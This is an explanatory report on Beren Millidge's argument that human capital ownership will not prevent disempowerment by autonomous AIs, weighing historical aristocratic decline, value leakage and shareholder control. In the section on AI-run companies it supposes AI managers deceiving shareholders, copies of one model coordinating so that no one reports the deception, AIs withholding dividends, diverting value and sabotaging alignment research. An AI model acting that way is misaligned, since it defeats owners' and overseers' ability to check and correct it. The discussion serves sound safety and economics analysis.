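# Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital will not prevent human disempowerment

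## What Millidge argues, and the comparison with the landed aristocracy

Many people who expect AI to take over most paid work also expect humans to stay in charge of the economy, because humans will own it. On this view, people would become rentiers, who live on income from property rather than work. They would own the land, factories, data centres and company shares that AI makes productive, and would receive the profits.

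Beren Millidge thinks this arrangement would not last. Millidge is an AI researcher, co-founder and chief scientist of the company Zyphra, and he earlier led research at Conjecture, where he worked on AI alignment. He published his case on his own blog on 12 May 2024. Later he cross-posted it to LessWrong, a forum where much of the writing on AI safety appears, and explained that a debate there about another post, on the role of capital in an AI future, had prompted him. That other post was almost certainly L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), which came out on 28 December 2024. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.)

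L Rudolf L argued that AI turns capital into a general substitute for people. At present, talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started earlier than SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX still beat it soundly. A brilliant AI engineer, by contrast, can be run in as many copies as someone will pay for. Money therefore buys more than before, people with only their work to sell lose their leverage, and states lose a practical reason to look after them. Astral Codex Ten's reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, spelled out an assumption behind this argument, that everyone will have about equally good AI investment advice and so earn about the same return, which leaves the distribution of wealth roughly fixed however fast the economy grows. L Rudolf L worries that today's owners will keep their lead for good, whereas Millidge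 worries that they too will lose out, to AIs.

### Assumptions and conclusion

In this debate, capital means assets that produce income. The human share is the fraction of all wealth that humans own, and it can fall even as the amount they own grows. If humans own all of an economy worth 100 and later own 500 out of 5,000, they are five times richer, but their share has dropped from 100% to 10%. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to steer its own future, which can also happen while living standards rise.

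Millidge starts from assumptions that favour his opponents. Humans own all the capital when the AI economy begins, and AI capabilities and their economic effects grow slowly, over years or decades. Peace holds and markets work. There are many AIs rather than one dominant system, and some are autonomous, meaning they pursue long-term goals and hold resources for themselves. This last assumption is substantive because, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out, present law does not recognise AIs as owners. Millidge mentions that AIs might fight back if humans tried to confiscate everything they earned, but he sets that possibility aside. His argument does not depend on anyone seizing human property. The claim that human property rights would stop being enforced is separate, and other people have made most of the case for it.

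He still concludes that the human share falls towards zero. He expects this to take many decades, perhaps centuries, depending on how quickly AIs can get energy, computing power and new infrastructure. Meanwhile, most people may live far better than anyone does now. People who start with capital and invest it well may see their fortunes grow quickly. Millidge also expects human political power to outlast human economic power, so that welfare states can pass some of the surplus to everyone else. He leaves open whether humans survive in the very long run, which depends on how hard AIs compete with one another and how much they want the same resources as people do.

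Millidge gives five reasons why owning capital will not prevent human disempowerment: new kinds of capital displace the old ones, nobody can buy a share of everything new, some of the income from human-owned capital goes to independent AIs, fast growth dilutes the original holdings, and a company's managers control it more than its owners do.

### The landowners' head start

A historical comparison underlies all five. Before the Industrial Revolution, Millidge writes, a small landowning class held almost all the capital in nearly every society, lived on its rents and ran the government. Industrialisation then required enormous sums for canals, railways and factories. Within one or two centuries the landowners went from the dominant force in society to a minor one, even though their wealth should have put them in an excellent position to own the new economy. In many countries this happened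 violently, but Millidge stresses that in many others it happened peacefully, and that the places where aristocrats kept the most control tend to be poor ones that never fully industrialised.

Part of his explanation is bargaining power. A landlord renting fields to farmers had many potential tenants and knew fairly precisely how much each field would yield. A factory owner needed far less land, could choose among many landlords, and knew much better than they did how much a factory would earn on a given site.

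The economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti proposed a different cause in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2008), a mathematical model of how parents shape their children's tastes. Parents in the model can put effort into teaching a child to be patient or to enjoy leisure. Patience is valuable in a family of craftsmen or merchants, where a son earns little at first and much more later, and where poor credit markets stop him from borrowing against the later income. It is less valuable in a landed family, whose rents arrive steadily whatever they do, so landowners teach their children to enjoy leisure while the middle classes raise savers. This makes little difference for generations because there is not much to invest in. Once factories arrive, saving earns a high return, and the savers overtake families who began far richer.

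If that is right, the aristocrats' trouble came from how they used their capital. This is somewhat more hopeful for human owners than Millidge's account, since people can decide to save more. But people living off their capital would spend their income, while an autonomous AI with no household to support could reinvest nearly all of its own. Doepke and Zilibotti also built their model to explain the landowners' fall, so it doesn't test when the fall came or how far it went.

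### What happened to the peers' money

The best British evidence on that comes from probate, the legal process that puts a value on what a person leaves at death. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) searched for the probate values of all 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years, and found 3,074. They then adjusted each value in two ways: for inflation, which shows whether peers became poorer, and for growth in GDP per head, which shows whether they fell behind the rest of the economy. The second is closer to what Millidge is asking.

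Peers' estates grew in real terms and held steady against GDP per head during the agricultural depression of the late nineteenth century, even though British farmland lost almost two thirds of its value. Historians have usually dated the aristocracy's decline from that depression, but when Bond and Morton tested for when the trend changed, they found the change among peers who came into their titles around 1922. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier study of the same kind of records, dates serious decline from the Second World War.

 

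According to an article in The Conversation on the same research, peers' average wealth fell from a high of more than £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century to about £5 million later, in today's money.

Even during the decline, peers kept up with other rich people. In most years their average estate was several times the average wealth of the richest 1% of Britons. But the rich as a whole lost ground, as the top 1%'s share of British wealth fell from around 70% at the end of the nineteenth century to less than 20% in the early 1980s. In inflation-adjusted terms, peers' estates moved roughly one for one with the wealth of that top 1%, and once Bond and Morton allowed for this, farmland prices had no detectable effect. Taxes probably did reduce estates. Parliament doubled the top rate of inheritance tax to 40% in 1920, and the average estate was nearly £10 million smaller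 in real terms for peers who inherited after the change than for those who inherited just before it. Some of that drop is avoidance, since probate doesn't record money moved into trusts or given away before death.

These findings are awkward for Millidge. Britain had been industrialising for well over a century before its peers began to lose ground, and Bond and Morton cite earlier work by Lindert which found that titled families and merchants pulled away from the middle class during the Industrial Revolution. War and taxation seem to have contributed more to the peers' eventual losses than competition from better businesses did. Astral Codex Ten considers a similar end likely for the AI fortunes L Rudolf L worries about, with voters taxing owners they no longer need. That would be a political defeat, whereas Millidge's argument is about owners losing ground in the market.

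The probate figures don't conclusively refute Millidge. Most large estates were tied up in family settlements, and Bond and Morton exclude settled wealth to keep their series consistent. They argue, reasonably, that income from settled land still fed into peers' personal fortunes, but a series that omits most of the land is weak evidence of what happened to landed wealth. Taylor, in *Peers, Buccaneers and Downton Abbey*, found that falling farm prices cut the incomes of landed estates and led peers to marry American heiresses and the daughters of British businessmen instead of brides from landed families. Probate records don't distinguish a fortune replenished by a dowry from one that never shrank.

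The peerage also admitted businessmen much richer than the old landed peers. According to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, these newcomers hid a decline between the wars by raising the peerage's average wealth. Their fortunes later fell faster than the older ones until the gap closed, which makes it hard to blame the decline on anything peculiar to landowners.

Since the 1980s, peers' estates have climbed back to Victorian levels in real terms, but they remain much smaller relative to the wider economy. This part of the record fits Millidge's argument well. Hereditary peers also no longer govern Britain. They were its ruling class through the House of Lords until the early twentieth century, but they lost most of that power in 1911, before their fortunes began to fall. Owning capital did not preserve their political control, but the order of their losses is the reverse of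 the one Millidge expects for humanity. He thinks humanity's economic power will fade first and its political power later.

British nobles may also have fared unusually well. Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (2019), in *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society*, sampled the probate inventories of more than 200 Swedish nobles for each of the years 1750, 1800, 1850 and 1900, a period that starts before industrialisation. Bond and Morton contrast the rich peers in their own study with these Swedish nobles, whose wealth was modest.

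### Rich heirs and revolutions

One LessWrong reader objected that the heirs of European nobility are still, on average, rich enough to live without working, so the historical comparison counts against Millidge's argument. Another replied that this counts only the people who still qualify as nobles. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles among 170 to 190 million inhabitants, while England and Scotland together had only 322 peers in 1707. The commenter estimated that if even one person in a thousand still lived off landed rents, there would be about 68,000 of them in the United Kingdom, whereas the objection was based on about 1,500 titled people.

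Both commenters have a point, because they are talking about different groups. A British title normally goes to one heir, along with most of the estate, so a study of peers follows only the child who inherits in each generation. Without such rules, fortunes break up quickly. Astral Codex Ten notes that if a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. A few hundred families can stay very rich while the class they came from disappears. The whole class is the better comparison for a claim about humanity's share.

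A different objection is that revolutionaries and governments, rather than markets, took the wealth of many aristocracies. Revolutionaries seized the French nobility's capital, as the LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* notes, and governments elsewhere broke up great estates through land reform. The post itself warns of a quieter process, in which a few insiders make law and finance so complicated that everyone else loses out by legal means. L Rudolf L relies on a history of inequality, *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that large reductions in inequality have always followed total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. The decline of the British aristocracy, which came after two world wars, fits that pattern.

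Millidge can accept all of this and still defend his argument. He concedes that the process was often violent and rests his case on the countries where it was not. The loss he describes also need not reduce inequality. When a mill owner overtakes a duke, the country may be as unequal as before, with different people at the top, so a history of levelling would not record the change. To support his argument, he needs evidence that old owners lost their share to new ones through ordinary business. The British record contains some, in the rich newcomers to the peerage, but much less than his summary of the aristocracy's fall suggests.

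### The winners were human

One LessWrong commenter, who agreed with most of the post, added that aristocrats were individuals who did not all share a single interest. Many gained from industrial growth, and some became industrialists themselves. The commenter thought humans could view the rise of AIs similarly and need not regard a peaceful loss of control as bad. Others replied that any takeover can look desirable if you adopt the winners' values, and that it is far from obvious the winners would care about us in return.

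Another commenter noted that the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats worked for themselves. If AIs can be reliably aligned, so that they act for the people they are meant to serve, and can still compete with AIs that are not, then the better parallel is an industrial revolution in which landowners with a given percentage of the capital also had that percentage of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. The actual landowners had no such workforce, and with one they would probably have kept most of what they had.

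Without such AIs, the comparison may be too comforting. The aristocrats lost ground to other humans, whom they could marry, go into business with or sit beside in the House of Lords, and their grandchildren could belong to both groups. The new rich also needed food, housing and medicine, so the economy they built kept producing what the aristocrats needed to live.

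## How the human share of wealth could shrink

Under Millidge's assumptions, AIs start with no wealth. The human share can fall only if some AIs acquire wealth and then increase it faster than humans increase theirs. The first four of his five reasons are ways this could happen.

### Old capital loses value

The Industrial Revolution created a new kind of capital almost from nothing. Factories were a less certain investment than farmland, but they could earn far more, and a successful owner could keep building them. Millidge expects AI to have a similar effect on today's capital. He suggests computing power, AI systems and even minds as possible new assets, and says that others are very hard to predict. Owners of older assets may move too slowly, because switching is expensive and the new assets are hard to understand.

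Housing is an obvious example of an asset that could grow in value more slowly than others. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, and that a cheap house is no use for making or running computers and robots. Newer assets can also lose value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics processors used for AI lose 30% of their value a year, where the old rule of thumb for capital was 5–10%. At 30% a year, a processor loses five sixths of its value in five years. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) notes that the same progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete. Investors who expect this will demand a higher return in advance, so mainly unexpected depreciation hurts them.

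Obsolescence lowers the human share of wealth once AIs own some capital, because their capital will be mostly new. If humans own all the capital and half of it becomes worthless, they still own all of what remains. If humans instead own old capital worth 100 and AIs own new capital worth 5, the AIs hold just under 5% of the total. When the old capital loses half its value, the AIs' share rises to about 9% without their having earned anything more.

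### No fund can buy every new firm

Millidge thinks diversification would fail to protect owners who can't predict which new capital will matter, though he considers it the natural reply to his argument. Index funds hold shares in every firm on a list of large companies, such as the S&P 500. These lists consist of established companies, but during a technological upheaval, most of the growth comes from firms that aren't on them yet. Nobody can buy shares in every startup, even within Silicon Valley. Venture capital funds come closest, but outsiders struggle to get into them and middlemen charge fees at each step.

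Some of the best new firms also need little outside money. Many early industrialists bought one factory or mine with a small loan and paid for the next out of the profits. Founders of successful web companies kept unusually large stakes because they, too, needed little outside money. So far, though, AI companies' chips and data centres have cost so much that founders have had to sell large stakes to investors, which gives owners of existing capital a better chance to buy in than Millidge's examples suggest.

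Small investors still miss much of the growth. According to Trammell and Patel, a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking business from older ones. These firms are usually private then, so only founders, early employees and private investors benefit. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess and that the firm would rather not publicise. Small investors can't afford to investigate as large ones can, so they offer less for the shares. Trammell and Patel add that public companies can own part of private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, and that AI might make such firms easier to value.

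Even the largest investor can't buy shares in a firm that doesn't exist yet. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, call the resulting danger displacement risk. In their model, innovation cuts existing firms' profits and makes older workers' skills less valuable, and generations can't share that risk with each other.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote from Chen's specification, applies the idea to AI. Investors in the model can buy listed AI shares but not the stakes of founders and early backers. In the main example, a leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the ordinary household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less than before. Listed AI shares offset part of this loss. When the chance of such a leap is 1% per period, investors therefore pay roughly twice as much for them, relative to dividends,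 as for other shares. The halving is an assumption of the model, so the paper is better evidence of what investors would pay for protection than of how much they stand to lose.

In all of this work, the gains go to humans. Trammell and Patel say that the sultan of Oman can invest in xAI while an American with an ordinary retirement account can't. That is bad for the American, but it doesn't change the human share of wealth. The share falls only if the founders or backers of new firms are AIs acting for themselves.

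### What owners fail to charge

An autonomous AI that starts with nothing must borrow or rent capital from humans. If the owners charged it everything the capital earned, it would never accumulate capital of its own. Millidge argues that owners can't charge this much because they don't know how much each AI could pay. He calls the income they fail to collect "value leakage".

Some invented numbers show how it works. Three AI ventures each want the same amount of computing power. With it, one venture would earn 100, another 60 and another 30, and each would pay up to that amount. Assume that all human owners act as a single seller, which is the best case for them, and that the computers already exist and cost nothing to run. The owners can't tell the ventures apart, so they have to set one price:

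| Price | Ventures that pay it | Owners receive | Ventures keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 40 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 100 |

The best price is 60. The most productive venture pays it and keeps 40, the middle one breaks even, and the weakest can't afford the computers. The two ventures that pay produce 160 in total, so an AI now owns a quarter of what the human-owned capital produced.

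A seller who knew the most each venture would pay would charge 100, 60 and 30, collect 190 and leave the ventures nothing. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. It requires the seller to understand every customer's business, and Millidge thinks such knowledge is least likely during an economic revolution, when even the founders may not know what their ventures are worth.

Competition between human owners makes the leak larger. If three people each owned one of the computers, each would rather cut the price than leave a machine idle, and the price would fall to 30 or less. The ventures would then keep at least 100 of the 190 they produced. One LessWrong commenter thought even Millidge was too optimistic here, because people bargain inconsistently and can be talked into bad deals, so an AI good at dealing with them would get better terms than this kind of analysis implies.

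But competition between AIs works in the owners' favour, and Millidge says much less about it. Founders get good terms today partly because there are few of them, whereas AI software can be copied. If ten copies of the best AI each had a plan worth 100 and wanted the same computers, they would bid against one another until the price was close to 100, and the computers' owners would receive almost all of the value.

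Owners can also ask for a share of the profits instead of a fixed price. A 90% stake in all three ventures would bring in 171 of the 190, even if nobody could tell the ventures apart. But a founder who can leave may refuse such terms. In *Drifting apart*, Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) cite theoretical work showing that because nobody can own an entrepreneur's skill, the best contract still leaves the entrepreneur a significant part of any success. That reasoning applies to an AI that is free to leave, but not to one that somebody owns.

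### How quickly a leak compounds

Millidge says the original owners of a growing economy have essentially no mathematical way to keep hold of it unless they capture all the new value. If newcomers get 1% of the new value in each round, they own 1% of the capital in the next round, and the original owners' share keeps shrinking by the same proportion. After *n* rounds, that share is 0.99ⁿ, which reaches one half in about 69 rounds. He thinks that real losses are much larger, that existing owners probably get less than half of new value, and that fast growth shortens the rounds.

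This version treats a 1% leak as the loss of 1% of everything humans own. In the pricing example, though, the leak reduces what the capital earns, and the owners keep the capital itself. This makes a very large difference. The following calculation is this report's, not Millidge's.

Let W be total wealth and W₀ its value at the start, when humans own all of it. All capital earns the same rate of return, and humans and AIs reinvest everything they receive. A fraction L of the return on human capital leaks to AIs. Total wealth then grows at the full rate of return, while human wealth grows at only (1 − L) times that rate. By the time total wealth has grown by a factor of W/W₀, human wealth has grown by (W/W₀)^(1−L). Dividing human wealth by total wealth gives:

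human share = (W/W₀)^(−L)

The share halves when total wealth has grown 2^(1/L)-fold.

| Leak (L) | Growth that halves the human share | Human share after 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 3% |
| 25% | 16-fold | 18% |
| 10% | about 1,000-fold | 50% |
| 1% | about 10³⁰-fold | 93% |

Millidge is right that any leak, however small, eventually takes the human share to zero. But with a leak of 1%, humans would still own most of the economy after any amount of growth that could plausibly happen on Earth. For comparison, the US economy grew about a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, according to Bernstein and Arnott's *Earnings Growth* (2003).

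With a 25% leak, as in the example of the three ventures, humans would lose half their share in about 85 years if the economy grew at 3.3% a year, the US average in the twentieth century. At 30% a year, it would take less than 11 years. After the economy had grown a thousandfold, humans would own 18% of all wealth and still be nearly 180 times richer than when they started. On these assumptions, whether Millidge's argument matters in practice depends on the size of the leak.

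However, the assumption that humans reinvest everything matters a lot, and it doesn't hold for people who live off their capital. Suppose the leak is only 1%, but humans spend 30% of their returns while AIs spend nothing. The leak gives the AIs a small initial sum, which then grows faster than human wealth. AIs own half of everything once total wealth has grown about 4,500-fold, instead of the 10³⁰-fold required if humans reinvest everything. Trammell and Patel make the same point about human families, arguing that when nearly all income comes from capital, those who persistently save more keep pulling further ahead.

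### What new firms have cost shareholders

Stock market records give a rough idea of how much existing owners lose to newcomers. Bernstein and Arnott compared dividends per share with economic growth in 16 countries from 1900 to 2000. On average, dividends per share grew 3.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy. In the seven countries that escaped serious war damage, the gap was 2.3 points.

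They then checked the American figure by a different method, comparing the total value of listed shares with a price index of the same shares. Between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, the ratio of total value to the index rose by a factor of 5.49. This implies that the number of shares grew by about 2.3% a year, after subtracting buybacks. Someone who owned 10% of the market at the start and kept the same shares would have owned less than 2% by the end.

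Bernstein and Arnott attribute this "two percent dilution" mainly to new enterprises. Gârleanu and colleagues also found a gap of about 2% a year, between the dividends per share of the S&P 500 and total dividends in the United States. The gap closes when they add back the shares that new companies brought into the index. An investor who tracks the index has to sell a little of each existing holding to buy shares in each new company, and so ends up owning a smaller fraction of the whole.

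The data give some support to Millidge's claim that upheaval speeds up the process. In the nine countries that war had devastated, the gap was 4.1 points, because rebuilding took large amounts of new share capital. Bernstein and Arnott suggested that rapid technological change might have the same effect, since obsolescence, like bombing, destroys a factory's value. They offered this as an analogy and didn't test it on a period of fast technological change.

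A 2% dilution also doesn't mean that existing shareholders lose 2% of their wealth. People who buy new shares add to the company's capital, and existing shareholders can use their dividends to buy some too. In Bernstein and Arnott's figures, total returns, which include dividends, beat economic growth in 14 of the 16 countries. American shares returned 6.7% a year after inflation, while the economy grew by 3.3%. Over a century at those rates, an investor who reinvested every dividend and paid no taxes or fees would multiply their wealth about 650-fold, while the economy would grow about 26-fold. Owners who lived on their dividends, as rentiers do, fell behind.

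Dilution in the United States has reversed since the turn of the century. MSCI's *Every Share Counts* (2025) found that buybacks exceeded new issues there between 2002 and 2025, while shareholders in countries including China, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were persistently diluted. In *Economic Growth = High Returns?*, Davis (2018) summarises a study of 43 markets from 1997 to 2017. New share issues held back sales per share by an average of 1.7% a year, but buybacks exceeded issues in 11 markets, including the United States.

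This seems to count against Millidge's argument, because the internet giants grew large during these years. Part of the explanation may be that new firms now stay private for longer. If so, some of the dilution no longer shows up in stock market data, which would fit the rise in private firms' share of corporate capital.

### When the entrepreneurs are owned

The founders in all of these records were people, and they kept what they made. Trammell and Patel think this will change, and their reason is the most serious objection to Millidge's argument about wealth. Today, founders' fortunes limit how much existing fortunes can outgrow others, because the biggest new fortunes don't all go to those who were already the biggest investors. Trammell and Patel call this "wealth churn", and expect it to end when the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". In the example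 of the three ventures, the 40 that leaked would go to whichever human owned the AI that earned it. Astral Codex Ten had already described a version of the idea, in which AI takes over starting businesses and nobody can become rich by founding one.

They predict almost the opposite of what Millidge does. Unless governments redistribute wealth, nearly all of it would end up with the people who were richest when AI replaced labour, or their heirs, especially those who saved most and invested for the long run.

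The LessWrong commenter who imagined that some industrialists were loyal to the landowners was relying more on loyalty than on legal ownership. With competitive aligned AIs, human owners would no longer have an information disadvantage, because their AIs could work out what each venture could pay. Some of the owners' income might still go to unaligned AIs, but if that portion were small, the human share of wealth would shrink slowly. If it were 5%, total wealth would have to grow about a million-fold before the human share halved, provided that humans save as much as AIs do.

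Trammell and Patel don't discuss AIs that hold property for themselves. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that they had assumed without saying so that AIs would not own capital, and argued that AIs will end up with all of it if they are allowed to own any. Trammell and Patel's own reasoning gives him some support. They expect wealth to go to investors who are patient, take the right amount of risk for long-run growth and can commit to continuing that way, and they note that AIs may find commitment much easier than people do. An AI that owned capital could outdo any human family in these respects. It would not start out rich, which would be a handicap if the best investments stay closed to small investors, but less of one as its capital grew.

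The two sides mostly disagree about who keeps the money an AI earns. If every AI works for a human owner, new firms and new kinds of capital will ruin some people and enrich others, but the human share of wealth will stay at 100%. Millidge's mechanisms can lower that share only if some AIs keep wealth for themselves.

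## Control of AI-run companies, and Millidge's limit on autonomous AI

Millidge's fifth reason is that people can own a business without controlling it. Even if humans owned every AI and every company, and no AI ever held property, the human owners might not decide what those companies did.

Shareholders already struggle to control human managers, who know far more about the company and may want different things from it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Managers also have more reason to pay attention, since the company is their job, while a shareholder may hold small stakes in hundreds of firms and gain little from studying any one of them. Much of what happens inside a firm depends on personal relationships and internal structures that outsiders can't easily follow. Millidge concludes that shareholders can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses.

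### How much shareholders control now

The classic study of the problem, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), sorted the 200 largest American companies outside banking by who controlled them. Berle and Means judged that managers controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's combined wealth, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge the managers.

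Large shareholders have since returned, in the form of fund managers, but they don't supervise companies much. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), studied BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together held about a fifth of the shares in S&P 500 companies. They estimated that these firms spent roughly 0.2% of their fee income, or less, on monitoring companies and deciding how to vote. An index fund manager has little reason to spend more, because it keeps only a small fraction of the gain from improving a company as fees, and rival funds holding the same shares benefit too.

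Yet Bernstein and Arnott's figures show that American shareholders did well over the twentieth century, despite having so little control. One LessWrong commenter argued that people happily buy shares because companies mostly do serve their shareholders, and that AI-run companies would likewise give most of their surplus to their owners. On this view, owners who can't run a company can still decide how to spend its profits, whether on art or on filling the world with happy lizards.

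That is a good reason not to equate a lack of day-to-day control with disempowerment. But profits reach shareholders today partly because auditors check the accounts, courts punish fraud, and other investors may buy a badly run company and replace its managers. Each of these checks requires people to understand what the managers have done.

### Why AI managers would be harder to supervise

Millidge expects AI managers to be smarter than their human overseers, to work faster and to handle more information. Speed alone could limit oversight. In a hypothetical company whose AIs make 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, a person who needs five minutes to check each decision could check only 96, or less than 1%. That person would have to trust a summary of the rest, which the AIs would probably write.

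He also expects AI-run companies to be more unified than human ones, and their AIs to coordinate easily with AIs elsewhere. A human chief executive who wants to deceive shareholders usually needs help from accountants and colleagues, any of whom might report the deception. If a company were staffed by copies of one AI, there might be no one inside who would report it. Dismissing the management would also achieve little if every available replacement ran on the same model.

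These problems are worse in unfamiliar industries. Investors can judge a supermarket by comparing it with other supermarkets, but Millidge thinks AI companies will grow fastest in new fields that human investors barely understand.

He therefore thinks humanity could pass a practical point of no return well before AIs own most of the economy. Humans would still legally own the companies and might still attend the meetings, but they could no longer change what the companies did.

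### AI advisers for the owners

Owners could use their own AIs to watch the managers. The AI researcher Tom Davidson relies on this idea in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He is replying to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper that cites Millidge and argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Davidson expects superhuman AIs to invest on people's behalf, much as venture capitalists do now, and thinks the AIs would have to be badly misaligned for this to fail. He adds that truthful AI advisers would warn owners and political leaders who were about to lose control.

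Millidge doesn't mind if humans make almost none of the decisions. He argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could get them more of what they want than they could by deciding for themselves. He also thinks this answers the worry about competition, because an owner who feared falling behind could let their AIs make as much money as possible without supervision and then collect it. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

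But an owner can safely stop checking only if the AI is trustworthy, and competition may push companies to use less trustworthy AIs. One of the paper's authors replied to Davidson that he expects safer AIs to perform much worse than less safe ones. In that case, companies would use misaligned AIs even if researchers knew how to build aligned ones.

How much competition hurts cautious companies depends on how much caution slows their growth. If supervising its AIs leaves a company 2% further behind an unsupervised rival each year, it will be half the rival's size after about 34 years. At 10% a year, that takes less than 7 years. Supervision also stops managers from diverting money, so owners should pay for it whenever it saves them more than it costs. But the company that treats its owners best isn't necessarily the one that grows fastest. A company whose AI managers refused to pay dividends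 and reinvested all profits could outgrow rivals with more obedient managers. Its shareholders would own an ever larger company on paper and never receive anything from it, which is the order of events Millidge predicts.

Another dispute is about whom the AIs would be aligned to. One of the paper's authors expects AIs inside large institutions to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the crown from about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects it in the king's name, but he now has almost no say. A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power so quietly, since one was beheaded and another lost his throne. Davidson asked why the people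 in charge wouldn't foresee the problem and change the AIs' goals.

They might see it coming and do nothing. Another participant in the discussion noted that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers and listen to them, so good advice may not be enough. Some owners might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it likes with what they own. Anyone who refused would have to compete with people who accepted.

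Davidson made the best case he could against his own view and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, people can compete only by using superintelligent AIs that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends and give people the small remainder. He still doubts this would last, because it requires AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Humans could set millions of such AIs to work on alignment. He thinks the AIs would probably either solve it or sabotage the work, and sabotage would be a more familiar kind of AI takeover.

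Davidson's reply therefore works well if alignment is reliable and does little to slow a company's growth. If alignment is reliable but slows growth substantially, shareholders would have to choose between control and growth, and those who chose control would own a shrinking part of the economy.

### Millidge's remedy

Millidge would rather stop AIs from becoming independent in the first place. He thinks humanity should prevent populations of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves economically, and should reserve coherent long-term agency for humans. He does not want to ban AI agents. An agent that automates a business process, or that contacts people and organises an event, seems relatively safe to him because its goal is limited and the job soon ends.

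To enforce the limit, he suggests rules that require a "human in the loop" (a person who takes part in important decisions), or at least systems that people can audit and control. These rules would remove one of the main commercial reasons for giving AIs ever more autonomy. He thinks regulation can be strong enough to do this, and cites nuclear power and genetic engineering as fields that it has stifled with much weaker justification.

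Millidge doesn't expect the limit to hold forever. Researchers will build independent AIs out of curiosity, malicious people will build them on purpose, and commercial pressure may produce them gradually. Once many different AIs exist, the ones best at copying themselves will spread, which he calls a kind of "AI cancer". Aligned AIs and humans would then have to stop any of them from gaining much power. These measures are meant to give people time until they can upload their minds to computers and merge with AI, after which he hopes humans and AIs can live as equals.

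One LessWrong commenter found this last step implausible, arguing that minds would be enhanced to different levels and the less enhanced would have no way to restrain the more enhanced. People who could turn wealth and power directly into intelligence would use that intelligence to gain more wealth and power. The commenter asked how well veganism was doing, as evidence of how a superior species treats an inferior one.

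Millidge's remedy is also ambiguous in a way that matters for control of companies. In places he wants humans to keep all long-term agency, but elsewhere he objects only to AIs whose long-term goals are independent of human instructions. An AI chief executive that carried out a ten-year plan for its shareholders would break the strict rule but might satisfy the looser one. The looser rule would keep AIs from owning things but leave shareholders with all the difficulties of supervising AI managers. The strict rule would address those difficulties, but companies would have to give up a great deal of useful work.

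### The market for long-term agents

Millidge thinks there is little economic incentive to build independent long-term agents, because controllable ones are more directly useful, and he finds this encouraging. A LessWrong commenter disagreed and argued that, as with employees, an AI that can pursue a goal coherently over a long period is worth more than one that can't, and is probably also better at staying on task. The commenter therefore expected companies to build long-term agents as fast as they could.

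Later evidence supports the commenter on the length of tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in a little under two years.

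These figures depend on estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler on LessWrong reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Ordinary work also seems to be much harder for AIs than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. The estimated length of tasks that AIs complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. The gap could delay AI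 managers by years, but it doesn't weaken the incentive to build them.

Companies already sell agents that keep running between requests. OpenAI launched its Dots in September 2026, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each one gets its own cloud computer. Depending on which accounts the user connects, Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things without waiting for a specific instruction. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots in December from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, and that Dots compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct.

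### Whose money the agents spend

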